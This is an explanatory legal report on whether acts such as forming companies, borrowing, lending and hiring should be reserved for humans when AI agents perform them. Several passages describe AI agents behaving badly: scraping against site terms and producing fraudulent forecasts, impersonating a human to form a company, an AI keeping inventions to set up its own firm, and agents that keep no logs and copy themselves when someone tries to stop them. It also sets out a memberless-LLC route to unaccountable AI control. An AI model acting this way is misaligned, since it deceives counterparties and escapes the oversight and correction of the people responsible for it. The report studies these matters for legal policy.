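# Which activities should be reserved for humans? Legal rules on AI agents that form companies, borrow, lend and hire

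## What a human-only rule is

A human-only rule is a legal rule that makes an act valid or lawful only if a human performs it, approves it or takes responsibility for it. Many such rules already exist. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, gives two examples. An airline pilot must be on board even though automated systems often fly the plane, and a doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. Business law seldom had to state such rules, because only people could do the work before there were AI agents. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending payments or signing up for services, without a person approving each step. Several American bills would bar AI from owning property or managing a company, while a draft law in Delaware and a bill in Argentina would give AI-run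 companies a legal form.

### A business that an agent starts

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to start a business selling refurbished bicycles and gives it a small budget. Over the next few days, without her reviewing any of its work, the agent files the formation papers for a company, applies for a tax number, opens a bank account, asks a lender for $50,000 to buy inventory and advertises for two mechanics.

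Most of these steps are already available to agents. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (28 May 2026), Arvanaghi announced that an agent could form a company and open its bank account in one conversation through the financial service Meow. Justice Conder's agent Manfred filed for its own tax number and obtained an insured bank account and a crypto wallet, according to a summary of the CoinDesk report *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*. Earning money is harder. The seven models in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) each had $300 and a computer, and none earned any revenue.

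Of these steps, getting a tax number is the clearest case where the law needs a human. A business that applies for one in the United States must name a "responsible party", someone who owns or effectively controls the business and manages its funds. The IRS's guidance, *Responsible parties and nominees*, requires this party to be a person rather than an entity, with an exception for government bodies. The person also needs a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, as the IRS explained when it stopped companies from using their own tax numbers to obtain more. So if Manfred's application met the rule, it gave a human's name and number, even if an AI filled in the form.

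The loan and the job advertisement are different. A lender needs a borrower that can owe money, and a mechanic needs an employer that can owe wages. Neither has to be human, so the bicycle company can fill both roles, but the AI agent can't. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes a site where agents already post tasks and pay people to do them, and points out that no legal system recognises the hiring party as a person. For the formation papers, the answer depends on the company law of the place where the agent files them.

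### Persons, tools and representatives

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings, whom the law calls natural persons, qualify. So do companies, which can own a van, sign a lease or sue a supplier.

AI systems are not legal persons today, so the agent in the bicycle case cannot own the bicycles or owe the $50,000, and the lender cannot sue it. Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* summarises the taskforce's view that AI has no legal personality under English law, so that under existing principles legal persons must be liable for the harm it does.

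An AI agent can still do things that would be unlawful if a human did them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a start-up whose human founder assigns the market research, the prototype and the investor pitch to separate agents. One may scrape websites against their terms of service, another may copy from patents, and a third may produce forecasts so optimistic that they amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. Kolt describes such agents as subjects of law in practice, since their conduct either complies with the law or violates it. However, someone other than the agent has to answer for the violation, and it is not always obvious who that should be.

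Attribution is the rule that treats an act done by software or an employee as the act of a particular legal person. The United Nations body for trade law has written a version for software, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which states may copy into their own statutes. Under the Model Law, the parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result does not by itself change this.

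If the bicycle agent orders 4,000 chains where a sensible buyer would order 40, the order is still the company's. But the wholesaler cannot rely on it if the company could not reasonably have expected the order and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The model law also prevents a party that breaks a legal rule from escaping the consequences merely because it used a machine, unless another law provides otherwise.

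In the example, the law first attributes the agent's acts to the woman, who set it going. Once the company exists and the agent works for it, the law presumably attributes them to the company. The change matters because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners do not pay its debts from their own property. If the shop fails, the lender can claim the company's stock and bank balance, but not the woman's house unless she personally guaranteed the loan.

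Some economists treat legal personhood for AI mainly as a question about money. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm. Zucca's first worry is that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread one business over many of them, each with very little capital. A creditor who won in court would then face a judgment-proof debtor, one with too little property to pay the award.

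An older argument is about whether software is a tool or a representative. The word "agent" can be confusing here, because lawyers use it for a representative, meaning a person, such as a sales manager, who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, treats computer programs as tools, calling them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

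Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports that most lawyers appear to accept this as the current position, but notes the words "at present" in the *Restatement* and lists scholars who reject the position. Their best argument is that the law of representatives already deals with people who use their own judgment and sometimes depart from instructions, which fairly describes AI agents. Kolt also describes AI agents as actors and no longer mere tools, but this refers to their behavior, not their legal status.

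Calling the software a representative may make its user less responsible. If the bicycle company authorised borrowing up to $20,000 and a human finance manager applied for $50,000, the company could argue that the manager had exceeded that authority. Unless the lender had good reason to believe the manager was authorised, the company might not owe the money, and the lender could then turn to the manager. If an AI agent made the same application, the lender would have no second person to turn to. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, objects to the analogy because it presumes some underlying responsibility on the part of the AI system. Treating the software as a tool avoids the problem, since the application is then the company's own.

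### Four things a rule can demand

Attribution ties an act to a legal person, which can be a company. A human-only rule goes further and requires a human being. It can require a human to hold a position, such as owner or director. It can make an act non-delegable, which means a human must perform it personally and may not hand it to an agent, human or artificial. It can also require a human to approve an act beforehand or answer for it afterwards.

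| What a human must do | The $50,000 loan application | What the AI agent may still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the position | The company must have a human director when it applies | Choose the lender, fill in the form and send it |
| Perform the act | A human must sign and submit the application personally | Compare lenders and draft every answer |
| Approve it beforehand | A human must agree to this loan before the application goes out | Everything except that decision |
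| Answer for it afterwards | A named human pays a penalty if the application is false, or repays the debt if the company cannot | All of it |

Suppose the application overstates the shop's sales. Under the first rule, the human director may never have seen the form, and whether the director is to blame depends on what other duties the law attaches to the post. A performance rule requires a human to sign the form, but that person may sign whatever the agent has drafted. Prior approval is better suited to catching the error, provided the person approving has the figures and the time to check them. A rule that makes a human liable afterwards does not require that person to check anything, although the prospect of paying is a reason to do so. It also lets the agent work at full speed, but it takes effect only after the money has moved, and the lender gains little if the liable person cannot pay.

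Real rules combine these demands or impose a different one from what a reader might expect. The American tax-number rule concerns position, since the responsible party must actually control the business but does not have to file the application. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* excludes nominees, people who hold a post in name while someone or something else decides. It allows another person to file online for the company if that filer keeps a form signed by the responsible party. An AI agent could type the application in such an arrangement but could not supply the responsible party's name or signature.

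Rinehart sorts existing American law in a similar way, by who may act, whether humans must be involved, who decides, who controls the machine and who bears responsibility. Occupational licences belong in the first category, and in Rinehart's view they exclude machines most strongly, because a machine cannot qualify for one. The duty of corporate officers to certify regulatory filings belongs under responsibility. Most of these categories fit the four demands above. Staffing rules, such as the American requirement of two crew members on a freight train, fit less well because they require human presence more than any particular act. The nearest equivalent in a company is a human director who sits on the board but has little to do.

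Rules also differ in what happens when they are broken. Suppose a company takes out a loan without the human involvement the rule requires. If the law makes the loan invalid, the lender may lose its contractual right to repayment. Every lender then has a reason to enforce the rule by asking for proof of a human before it pays out, but lenders who are honestly mistaken bear the loss. If the law makes the loan unlawful but still enforceable, the company owes the money and someone pays a fine.

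### Oversight and consciousness

A human-only rule reserves a particular act or post for a human, whereas human oversight, in the general sense common in AI policy, means that people watch a system and can step in. The bicycle company could oversee its agent closely, with an employee following its activity all day and able to shut it down, and still send a loan application that no human had approved. It could also have a human sign the application and leave the agent unwatched for the rest of the year.

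Under the UN model law, a contract does not lose its validity solely because no natural person reviewed the steps that formed it. But according to UNCITRAL's guide to the model law, other laws may restrict automated systems for reasons specific to those systems, and the guide mentions requirements for human-centric design. A legislature could therefore adopt the model law and separately require a human signature on business loans. This would be an exception to the model law's general principle that transactions should not face different rules just because a machine took part, and the legislature would presumably have to justify making it for loans.

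Whether AI systems are conscious is a separate question. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing, and New Zealand has given legal personality to a river. A newborn child is conscious and a natural person but cannot take out a business loan. Somebody who believed that an AI agent had experiences could still want a human to sign for the $50,000, perhaps because a human has savings that a creditor can reach. It would also be consistent to find the idea of AI consciousness absurd and favour a company form for AI-run businesses, because creditors would then know whom to sue.

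### The main positions

Those who would reserve the acts for humans fear what ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, calls "humanless companies", which may have nobody whom the threat of prison could deter. Officials and businesspeople in Delaware would instead admit agents under a new company form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). They wrote in Fortune (2026) that an AIC would operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own rules. The AIC was still a proposal in November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A third group would regulate agents by other means. Desai and Riedl (2026) propose doing so through the design of the software, while Kolt recommends better visibility into what agents do and clearer liability for the people who build and use them.

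## What the law asks of an AI agent that forms and runs a company

The bicycle agent can draft all the paperwork for a new company, but whether a human must take part depends on the step and the kind of company. Delaware, where many large American businesses have their legal home, offers two main kinds. A corporation has shareholders, who elect a board of directors to run it. A limited liability company (LLC) has members, who own it and can arrange its management largely as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. The ordinary British company is closer to the corporation.

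### Signing the formation papers

A Delaware corporation begins when a founder, the incorporator, signs and files a certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the incorporator can be "any person, partnership, association or corporation", so an existing company can found a new one. The certificate gives the incorporator's name and mailing address. An electronic signature is enough, and signing affirms under penalty of perjury that the facts in the certificate are true.

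An LLC takes less paperwork to form. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires one or more "authorized persons" to sign a certificate that gives the company's name, its registered office and its registered agent, who receives legal papers for it in Delaware. The certificate does not have to list the members or managers. A person may also sign through an agent without giving that agent written authority, and the filer does not have to prove any authority to the state.

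If the woman tells her software to apply her electronic signature, she is probably the signatory, since the law treats the software as her tool. She then risks a perjury charge over a form she may never have read. The risk is smaller if the company is an LLC, because the signatory affirms the facts only to the best of her knowledge and belief, and the Act defines knowledge as what a person actually knows.

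Software that signed in its own name would be in a weaker position, because the Act's definition of a person covers humans, partnerships, companies, trusts, governments and any other "individual or entity" but does not mention software. The filing office might not notice that software had signed, as it does not ask for proof of authority. An LLC is formed if the filing substantially complies with the Act, but it is unclear whether a certificate signed only by software would meet that test.

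In the United Kingdom, under the *Company formation* part of the Companies Act 2006, one or more persons sign a memorandum stating that they wish to form the company and agree to become its members, meaning its owners. The application form requires a name and address for each of them. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network points out in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that humans and companies get their names and addresses from public registries, but AI agents have no formal way to acquire them.

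### Owning the company

Neither Delaware nor the United Kingdom requires a company's immediate owner to be human. A Delaware LLC needs at least one member, which can be another company but not the AI agent, because the agent is not a person under the Act. In the bicycle case, the owner would be the woman or a company she already owns.

Because companies can own companies, there may be several companies between an LLC and its human owner, or no human owner at all. Two LLCs could apparently become each other's only member, so that each had the member the Act requires although no human owned either. Knobel describes such circular ownership as a risk that existed long before AI.

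### Directing the company

Delaware law is strictest about a corporation's board. The Delaware Code requires at least one director, and every director must be a natural person. Others may manage the business under the board's direction, so the agent can do daily work such as pricing bicycles and ordering parts.

Directors can also approve decisions without meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. They can give this consent up to 60 days before it takes effect. The woman could agree in March to a lease that the agent signs in April, but she could not use this provision to approve a year of leases in advance.

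The law is less clear on how little a director may safely do. The Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, its employees and carefully chosen experts. It does not mention software, so a director sued for relying on an AI agent's bad forecast might have to argue that the forecast was part of the company's records, or that one of the listed people had presented it.

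Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would let directors rely on algorithms as they rely on human subordinates, provided they have good reasons for their confidence. In Fagan's example, a firm's software prepares tax returns and updates its own knowledge of the tax code. If the software became better than human specialists, the directors might only have to check that it stayed better. Katja Langenbucher, whom Fagan cites, sets a higher standard by requiring a board that delegates decisions to AI to keep some power to overrule it.

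A founder might try to get around the board by giving its powers to an LLC that follows software. A Delaware corporation's certificate may give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and that provision does not repeat the requirement that directors be natural persons. Fagan, however, finds the natural-person limit on directors across American jurisdictions. The model act that many states follow lets shareholders abolish the board if they all agree, but Fagan notes that they then keep control themselves.

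LLCs have no such limit. The Act defines a manager as a person whom the operating agreement names or designates, and that person can be a company. The agent cannot be a manager, but the agreement can require the LLC to do what the agent decides.

British law falls between the two. *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* (2006) requires at least one director who is a natural person, and human directors must be at least 16. According to the official note to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), a company can sit on another company's board but cannot be its sole director. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one within a period of one to three months. A company that ignores the order commits an offence, and so does every officer at fault, but the Act does not dissolve the company for this.

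Parliament has passed a stricter British rule that would require every director to be human, make any other appointment void and remove most existing corporate directors after a year. By August 2026 the government had brought it into force only for specified purposes. An Oxford Law Blogs post (2017) objects to such rules because they prevent companies from hiring a specialist firm to serve as the board. The post's proposal, developed with the legal scholar Todd Henderson, was about professional service firms, and it would support an AI director only if the AI belonged to a firm that could answer for its decisions.

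### Names that officials can use

The LLC Act also requires a human contact. Every Delaware LLC must give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive communications. This contact can be a member, manager, officer, employee or someone else the company designates. The registered agent may be a company, but if it serves more than 50 businesses, it must have a human officer, director or managing agent at its office during normal business hours.

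The contact does not have to own the company, understand its business or make any of its decisions. The registered agent keeps the contact's details, which do not have to appear on the public certificate. But if the company fails to supply a contact, the registered agent may resign, and the company loses its certificate if it does not find a new one within 30 days.

The United Kingdom requires more public information about the people in charge of a company. The government's *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* confirms that new directors must now verify their identity at incorporation.

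### A company whose only member leaves

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern noticed that these flexible LLC rules could give software practical control of a legal person. Fagan sets out the argument from Bayern's papers. In the bicycle case it would work like this:

1. The woman forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to take whatever actions the software specifies.
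3. She withdraws from the LLC and nobody replaces her.

The LLC still owns the bicycles and the bank account, and it can still owe money and sue. Its agreement also still requires it to follow the software. The AI agent now directs a legal person that has no owner, though the agent is not a legal person itself.

The same plan works badly with other legal forms. A corporation would still need human directors. Two people could form a partnership, commit it to following software, and then leave. But the law defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and Fagan doubts that it could lawfully continue after both people had left.

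For LLCs, the argument depends on what happens after the last member leaves. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for the American states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The statute also lists the grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement cannot change. As Fagan explains, the list covers cases such as fraud, illegality and oppression but omits the absence of members. The drafters could have listed the 90-day limit if they had meant it to be compulsory, so an operating agreement might be able to extend or remove it.

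New York law gives Bayern stronger support. The statute Bayern quotes allows a memberless LLC 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement". Bayern sees this as close to explicit permission for a company to continue indefinitely without anyone in charge.

Delaware's statute is less permissive than New York's may appear to be. A Delaware LLC without members can avoid dissolution in two ways. The last member's personal representative, such as an executor, can agree to continue the company and either join it or nominate someone else to join. Or a new member can join under a clause in the operating agreement written for this situation. Either step must happen within 90 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

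The provision sets no maximum, so the woman could choose a period of 50 years. But both methods end with the admission of a new member, so the text allows a long gap without members, though not a company that never has members again. The admission also takes effect retroactively, from the moment the last member left. A bank that lends to the company in the third year may not know whether the company will later count as having continued or as having dissolved before the loan.

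Dissolution might not stop the software either. A Delaware LLC remains a separate legal entity until its certificate is cancelled, which normally happens after someone settles its affairs. The Act gives that job to managers, or to members or someone they approve. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can step in if a member, a manager, or a member's representative or assignee applies. A company with none of these people might be legally dissolved while its software kept buying bicycles. In practice, losing its registered agent could then threaten the company more than losing its last member.

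A Delaware nonstock corporation, the form that many charities and clubs use, may suit the idea better. It should have members, but under the Code it does not dissolve for lack of them, which removes the 90-day problem. Its certificate can also replace the usual rules on how a board manages the business. The Code still refers to a governing body, though, so it is unclear whether a nonstock corporation could operate with no human at all.

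### Gervais and Nay against Fagan

Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the question to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. They claimed that several American states have no law that clearly bars an AI agent from running a company without any human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat the claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*.

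To examine ownership, Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds Orphan AI to find inventions that could link existing patents, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI keeps some of the inventions to itself and sets up Orphan, Inc. to sell medical software based on them. Fagan concludes that present law would prevent the AI from setting up Orphan, Inc., because an AI cannot establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee it. The AI might in theory create an LLC or a partnership without members, but Fagan considers these temporary and is uncertain whether they would be lawful after 90 days.

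Both claims could be true of the same state. Gervais and Nay wrote about an AI operating a company, which a human may have founded before leaving, while Fagan's hypothetical is about an AI founding one. Software might be unable to sign the certificate that forms an LLC but still able to run an LLC that a human had formed.

Gervais and Nay do disagree with Fagan about an LLC that continues after its grace period. Gervais and Nay think it is enough that no statute clearly forbids the arrangement. Fagan thinks that entities without human managers are "likely prohibited", even though Fagan's own reading of the model statute favours Bayern. On the wording alone, Gervais and Nay have a fair case in New York and under the model statute, but a weaker one in Delaware, where a new member must eventually join. This kind of legal argument is also a poor basis for a business, since a bank can refuse an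 account to a company whose existence is in doubt.

The larger disagreement is about what the law should do. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think a ban would be futile and would give autonomous systems a recognised legal form, the AIC. Fagan would assign each system an owner. If lawmakers did allow Orphan, Inc. to exist, Fagan would give it to Parent under the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf.

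When nobody can trace a system to its creator, Fagan would usually give ownership of it to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. Governments or charities could offer bounties for systems that cost more to capture than they are worth. Fagan's proposal partly answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that nobody owns the agents that other agents create unprompted. Cowen worried that people could program an AI to serve them, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free.

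### Registers of beneficial owners

A beneficial-owner register is supposed to name the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if other companies stand in between. British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control" since 2016. According to RPC's *Guide to people with significant control* (2025), they no longer have to keep their own registers after 18 November 2025 but must still send the information to Companies House, the public registry.

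If the woman holds all the shares in a British bicycle company, the register names her, even if the agent makes every decision. If she holds them through another British company, the register may name that company instead. *Information about people with significant control* (2024) allows this when the second company has to make its own disclosures and would count as a controller if it were an individual. Anyone looking for the woman can then check the second company's entry.

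The method depends on eventually finding a human. Suppose a Delaware LLC with no members owns the shares. The LLC probably lacks the kind of disclosure duties that would qualify it for listing on the British register, so the search continues to the individuals behind it, and there are none. The AI agent cannot be listed because it is not an individual. An entry without a human would not prove that software was in charge, because a company with five equal and independent shareholders may also have nobody to list. The usual threshold is more than 25% of the shares or votes.

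The United States began collecting beneficial-owner reports in 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. Under that rule, a Delaware LLC would not have to tell FinCEN whether any human owned it.

Knobel argues that AI could make the concept of beneficial ownership obsolete. In one example, somebody asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides to test its design by selling shoes. The agent could impersonate a human to form a company, or buy a shelf company, one registered earlier and never used. Estonia allows people to form a company online in under two hours. The person who wrote the prompt never intended to start a business and may not know that one exists.

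In that example the register would look normal because it would show a human name, though a false or stolen one, which better checks could expose. In Bayern's case the documents are accurate and there is no human left to name, so fixing the problem requires a change in company law. Knobel identifies no company without humans but thinks some may already exist, and warns that outsiders might never find out, because few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the 2025 Financial Secrecy Index have public ownership registers.

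Knobel proposes that every company include a "minimum human" who takes part in it and accepts liability when no other human can be held to account. Countries could require this person to live where the company is formed and to prove their identity at a police station or bank. Knobel would repeat the check whenever ownership changes, because an agent could otherwise buy a company that a human had properly formed. The repeated check would also apply to the woman's withdrawal in Bayern's plan if the law treated leaving a company without a replacement as a change of ownership.

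### The steps one by one

The table applies these rules to the bicycle company. "Perform" means doing the practical work with a human's or company's authority, and the "legal party" is whoever holds the resulting right, duty or post.

| Step | Can the agent prepare it? | Can the agent perform it? | Can the agent be the legal party? | Must a human take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and file a Delaware certificate | Yes | Probably, by applying an authorised person's signature | No | Not expressly; a company can be the founder |
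| Sign a UK memorandum | Yes | Possibly, in the same way | No | Not as a subscriber; a company can sign |
| Own the company | Yes, the paperwork | Yes, it can carry out the owner's instructions | No | Not as the immediate owner |
| Serve as a Delaware corporation's director | Yes, board papers and drafts | No | No | Yes, every director |
| Serve as a UK company's director | Yes, board papers and drafts | No | No | Yes, at least one director |
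| Manage a Delaware LLC | Yes | Yes, if the operating agreement allows it | No | No; a company can be the manager |
| Act as a Delaware LLC's contact | Yes, the contact details | It can sort messages but cannot replace the contact | No | Yes |
| Obtain a US tax number | Yes | It can type the application | No | Yes, as the responsible party |
| Report a UK company's controllers | Yes | It can send the information | No | Yes, if an individual qualifies; some entries name a company |

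## What the law asks of an AI agent that borrows, lends or hires

### Contracts made by software

Once the bicycle company exists, its agent can start making contracts for it. American law has provided for this since about 2000, mainly through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law for the states, and its federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception.

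Both statutes refer to "electronic agents", a wider term than AI agents. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover any program that independently starts an action, or responds to one, without an individual reviewing it at the time. An online bookshop in 1999 had an electronic agent in this sense, and the bicycle company has one too.

Section 14 of UETA makes the resulting contracts binding. Under the version in force in Minnesota Statutes (2025), electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the bicycle agent and a wholesaler's sales software agree on a sale of 40 chains at three in the morning, the two companies have a contract even if no one at either was awake. Ordinary contract law then governs what the terms mean.

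The contract binds the companies, not their software. Like the *Restatement*, UETA treats the program as its user's tool. Under UETA, the intention to make a contract comes from how the user programmed and used the software. Under E-SIGN's *General rule of validity* (U.S. Code, 2010), nobody can reject a contract solely because software helped to form it, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN's definition of a person includes individuals, companies, estates and "any other legal or commercial entity". The same set of definitions treats software separately, as a means that somebody uses, which weakens any argument that an AI agent fits that last phrase.

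UETA also gives people a limited right to undo mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software. A customer who orders 11 bicycles instead of one can cancel if the shop's agent gave no chance to correct the mistake. The customer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the bicycles and not have benefited from them. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites the right as a reason for shopping assistants to ask for confirmation before they buy. The bicycle company could not use this right to cancel its own agent's order for 4,000 chains and would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

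Attribution also covers what software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

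Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

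The result is unsurprising, but the case is weak authority. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained why it should escape liability. Rivers also decided the case on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thorough testing might be a defence to such a claim, but it would not be a defence against a contract the company's software had made under UETA, because nobody has to prove carelessness to enforce a contract.

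### When nobody stands behind the agent

Moffatt knew whom to sue, but Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* considers agents that nobody can usefully trace to an accountable human or institution. Some people release such agents on purpose. In other cases, the creator may die or live where foreign courts have no reach, or agents may create further agents until the link to the first user is lost.

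An AI agent's creator is still liable while in hiding, even if collecting from them is hard. If the creator has died, their estate might have to answer for the agent. E-SIGN's condition fails outright only if there is no person to whom the law can attribute the agent's actions.

If a wholesaler sends goods on credit to an AI agent with no legal person behind it, nobody owes the price. If the agent pays first and the wholesaler sends nothing, the agent cannot sue. Trade for immediate payment might still work, since most sales go through without a dispute. A loan is harder because the lender has to rely on a promise that no legal person has made.

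Having a human sign for the agent does not solve this. The *Restatement* definition that Kolt quotes describes representation as a relationship between one person and another, so the software cannot be the party represented. Under another *Restatement* rule, someone who signs for a party they know does not exist or cannot make contracts becomes a party to the contract, unless the other side agreed otherwise. A person who signed a $50,000 loan for an ownerless agent would probably have to repay it themselves.

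### One loan, from application to default

The bicycle company's own loan is easier. Before an American bank opens an account for a company, including a loan account, it must collect the company's name, address and tax number. It must also identify every human who owns 25% or more of the company and, in every case, one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. The woman in the bicycle case meets both tests. Banks must still collect this information even though a 2025 exemption freed American companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN.

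The U.S. Code defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. The company is legally a person, so its agent can apply the company's signature if somebody has given the agent the power to borrow. A careful lender will ask for proof of that power, such as the operating agreement.

The lender also wants security, which is the right to take and sell the bicycles if the company does not pay. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that the states have adopted, sets the rules. The company must have rights in the bicycles and normally signs an agreement describing them. The lender files a public notice under the company's registered name so that other lenders can find it. UETA and E-SIGN largely leave security to Article 9, which also accepts electronic signatures.

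If the company stops paying, the lender can take the bicycles and sue the company for the rest. The company can file for bankruptcy. Lenders to small firms often require the owner's personal guarantee.

The outcome would differ for two less common borrowers: Bayern's LLC, which acts as its software directs after its last member has left, and an agent with neither an owner nor a company.

| Step | LLC without members | Agent without an owner or company |
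|---|---|---|
| Bank's identity check | Fails, because no individual controls the company | Fails, because the agent has no legal identity to verify |
| Signature | Probably valid, since the LLC is a legal person using software | There is no person whose signature it could be |
| Security | The LLC can pledge its bicycles | The agent owns nothing it could pledge |
| Default | The lender can take the bicycles and sue the LLC, but has no guarantor | The lender has no borrower to sue |

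If the LLC has not dissolved, only the bank's identity check clearly stops it from borrowing. The human contact that Delaware requires is not enough to pass the check, because that person need not control the LLC. But the check applies only to banks and certain other financial firms. Many other lenders are not covered, and one of them could perhaps lend to the LLC lawfully if it were willing to deal with a borrower that had nobody in charge.

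### Money for agents that have no owner

An agent can avoid the bank by using a crypto wallet. Nobody has to show a passport to create a wallet, and whoever holds its private key can move the coins. The agent can therefore control money even though it cannot own it. Pearson notes that some platforms already let people create agents that have crypto to spend, keep no activity logs and copy themselves when somebody tries to stop them.

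A wallet even gives access to a kind of credit, because some lending programs on public blockchains don't check the borrower's identity. The borrower first deposits crypto worth more than the loan, and the program allows the deposit to be sold if its value falls too far. This is useful to a trader who needs cash but wants to keep some coins, though it is little use to a new bicycle shop, which might have to deposit $75,000 to borrow $50,000.

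Pearson asks whether ownerless agents would behave better if the law required them to hold money it could take away, much as banks must hold capital against losses. Pearson presents this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. It would work only if an agent lasted long enough to be punished, valued money, and kept the money where a court could reach it.

It is unclear what part of an agent would have to last, because an agent is a script that calls a model, and the same script can call a different model with different memories tomorrow. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, whom Pearson discusses, avoid this problem with a type of company they call an A-Corp. The company gets a digital certificate, and whoever signs with the matching private key acts for it. Pearson objects that their design assumes a human owner, so it doesn't fit an ownerless agent. A fine on the company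 might also fail to affect the software that made the decision, since the software could share the key or move to another company.

Pearson is more confident that agents would value money, because they need computing power and someone has to be paid for it. The law can also use that need to put some pressure on agents. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, and says every law-abiding provider may refuse to serve it. Pearson would start with the companies that sell computing power, though an agent that runs on private hardware or uses a foreign provider could escape. Agents that invented their own currency would still need some ordinary money, because the sellers of chips and electricity want money they can spend.

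The plan is also circular, as Pearson admits. If an agent must deposit capital before it can register, it must first earn the money while unregistered or borrow it. A very high deposit would drive agents away from the register, just as extreme capital requirements for banks would push lending towards less regulated firms.

An agent that could not afford the deposit might pay a human nominee to open an account for it. Anyone the agent harmed could then sue the nominee, who may have too little money to pay a judgment and could not recover anything from the agent.

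Insurance might be more practical. Drivers buy insurance rather than keep enough cash to pay for a serious crash, and Pearson suggests that agents could likewise have to buy cover before they do anything risky. The insurer would base the price on the agent's record. But an agent that can take on a new legal identity can leave a bad record behind, and its next insurer would charge too little.

Pearson concludes that holding capital might make a mostly well-behaved agent more careful but would probably not deter a malicious one. Capital is easier to justify as a source of compensation, since a deposit can pay a victim even if the risk of losing it doesn't change the agent's behavior. Maritime law already lets courts seize and sell a ship when its owner is bankrupt or unknown. Lenders who relied on a similar remedy, though, could lend only against assets that can already be seized, as the blockchain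 programs do, so an ownerless agent would still have difficulty borrowing without collateral.

### Deciding on loans and making them

Suppose the bicycle company lets customers pay over twelve months, and its agent decides who qualifies. The company is still the lender, so it has to follow the rules on credit.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations generally give a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Writing that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. No human has to make or review the decision, but the company must be able to find out why its agent refused. The Act also covers business borrowers, with some differences, so the bicycle company could ask why a bank had turned down its own $50,000 application.

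European law comes closer to a human-only rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by other law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in, so a human may become involved only after a refusal.

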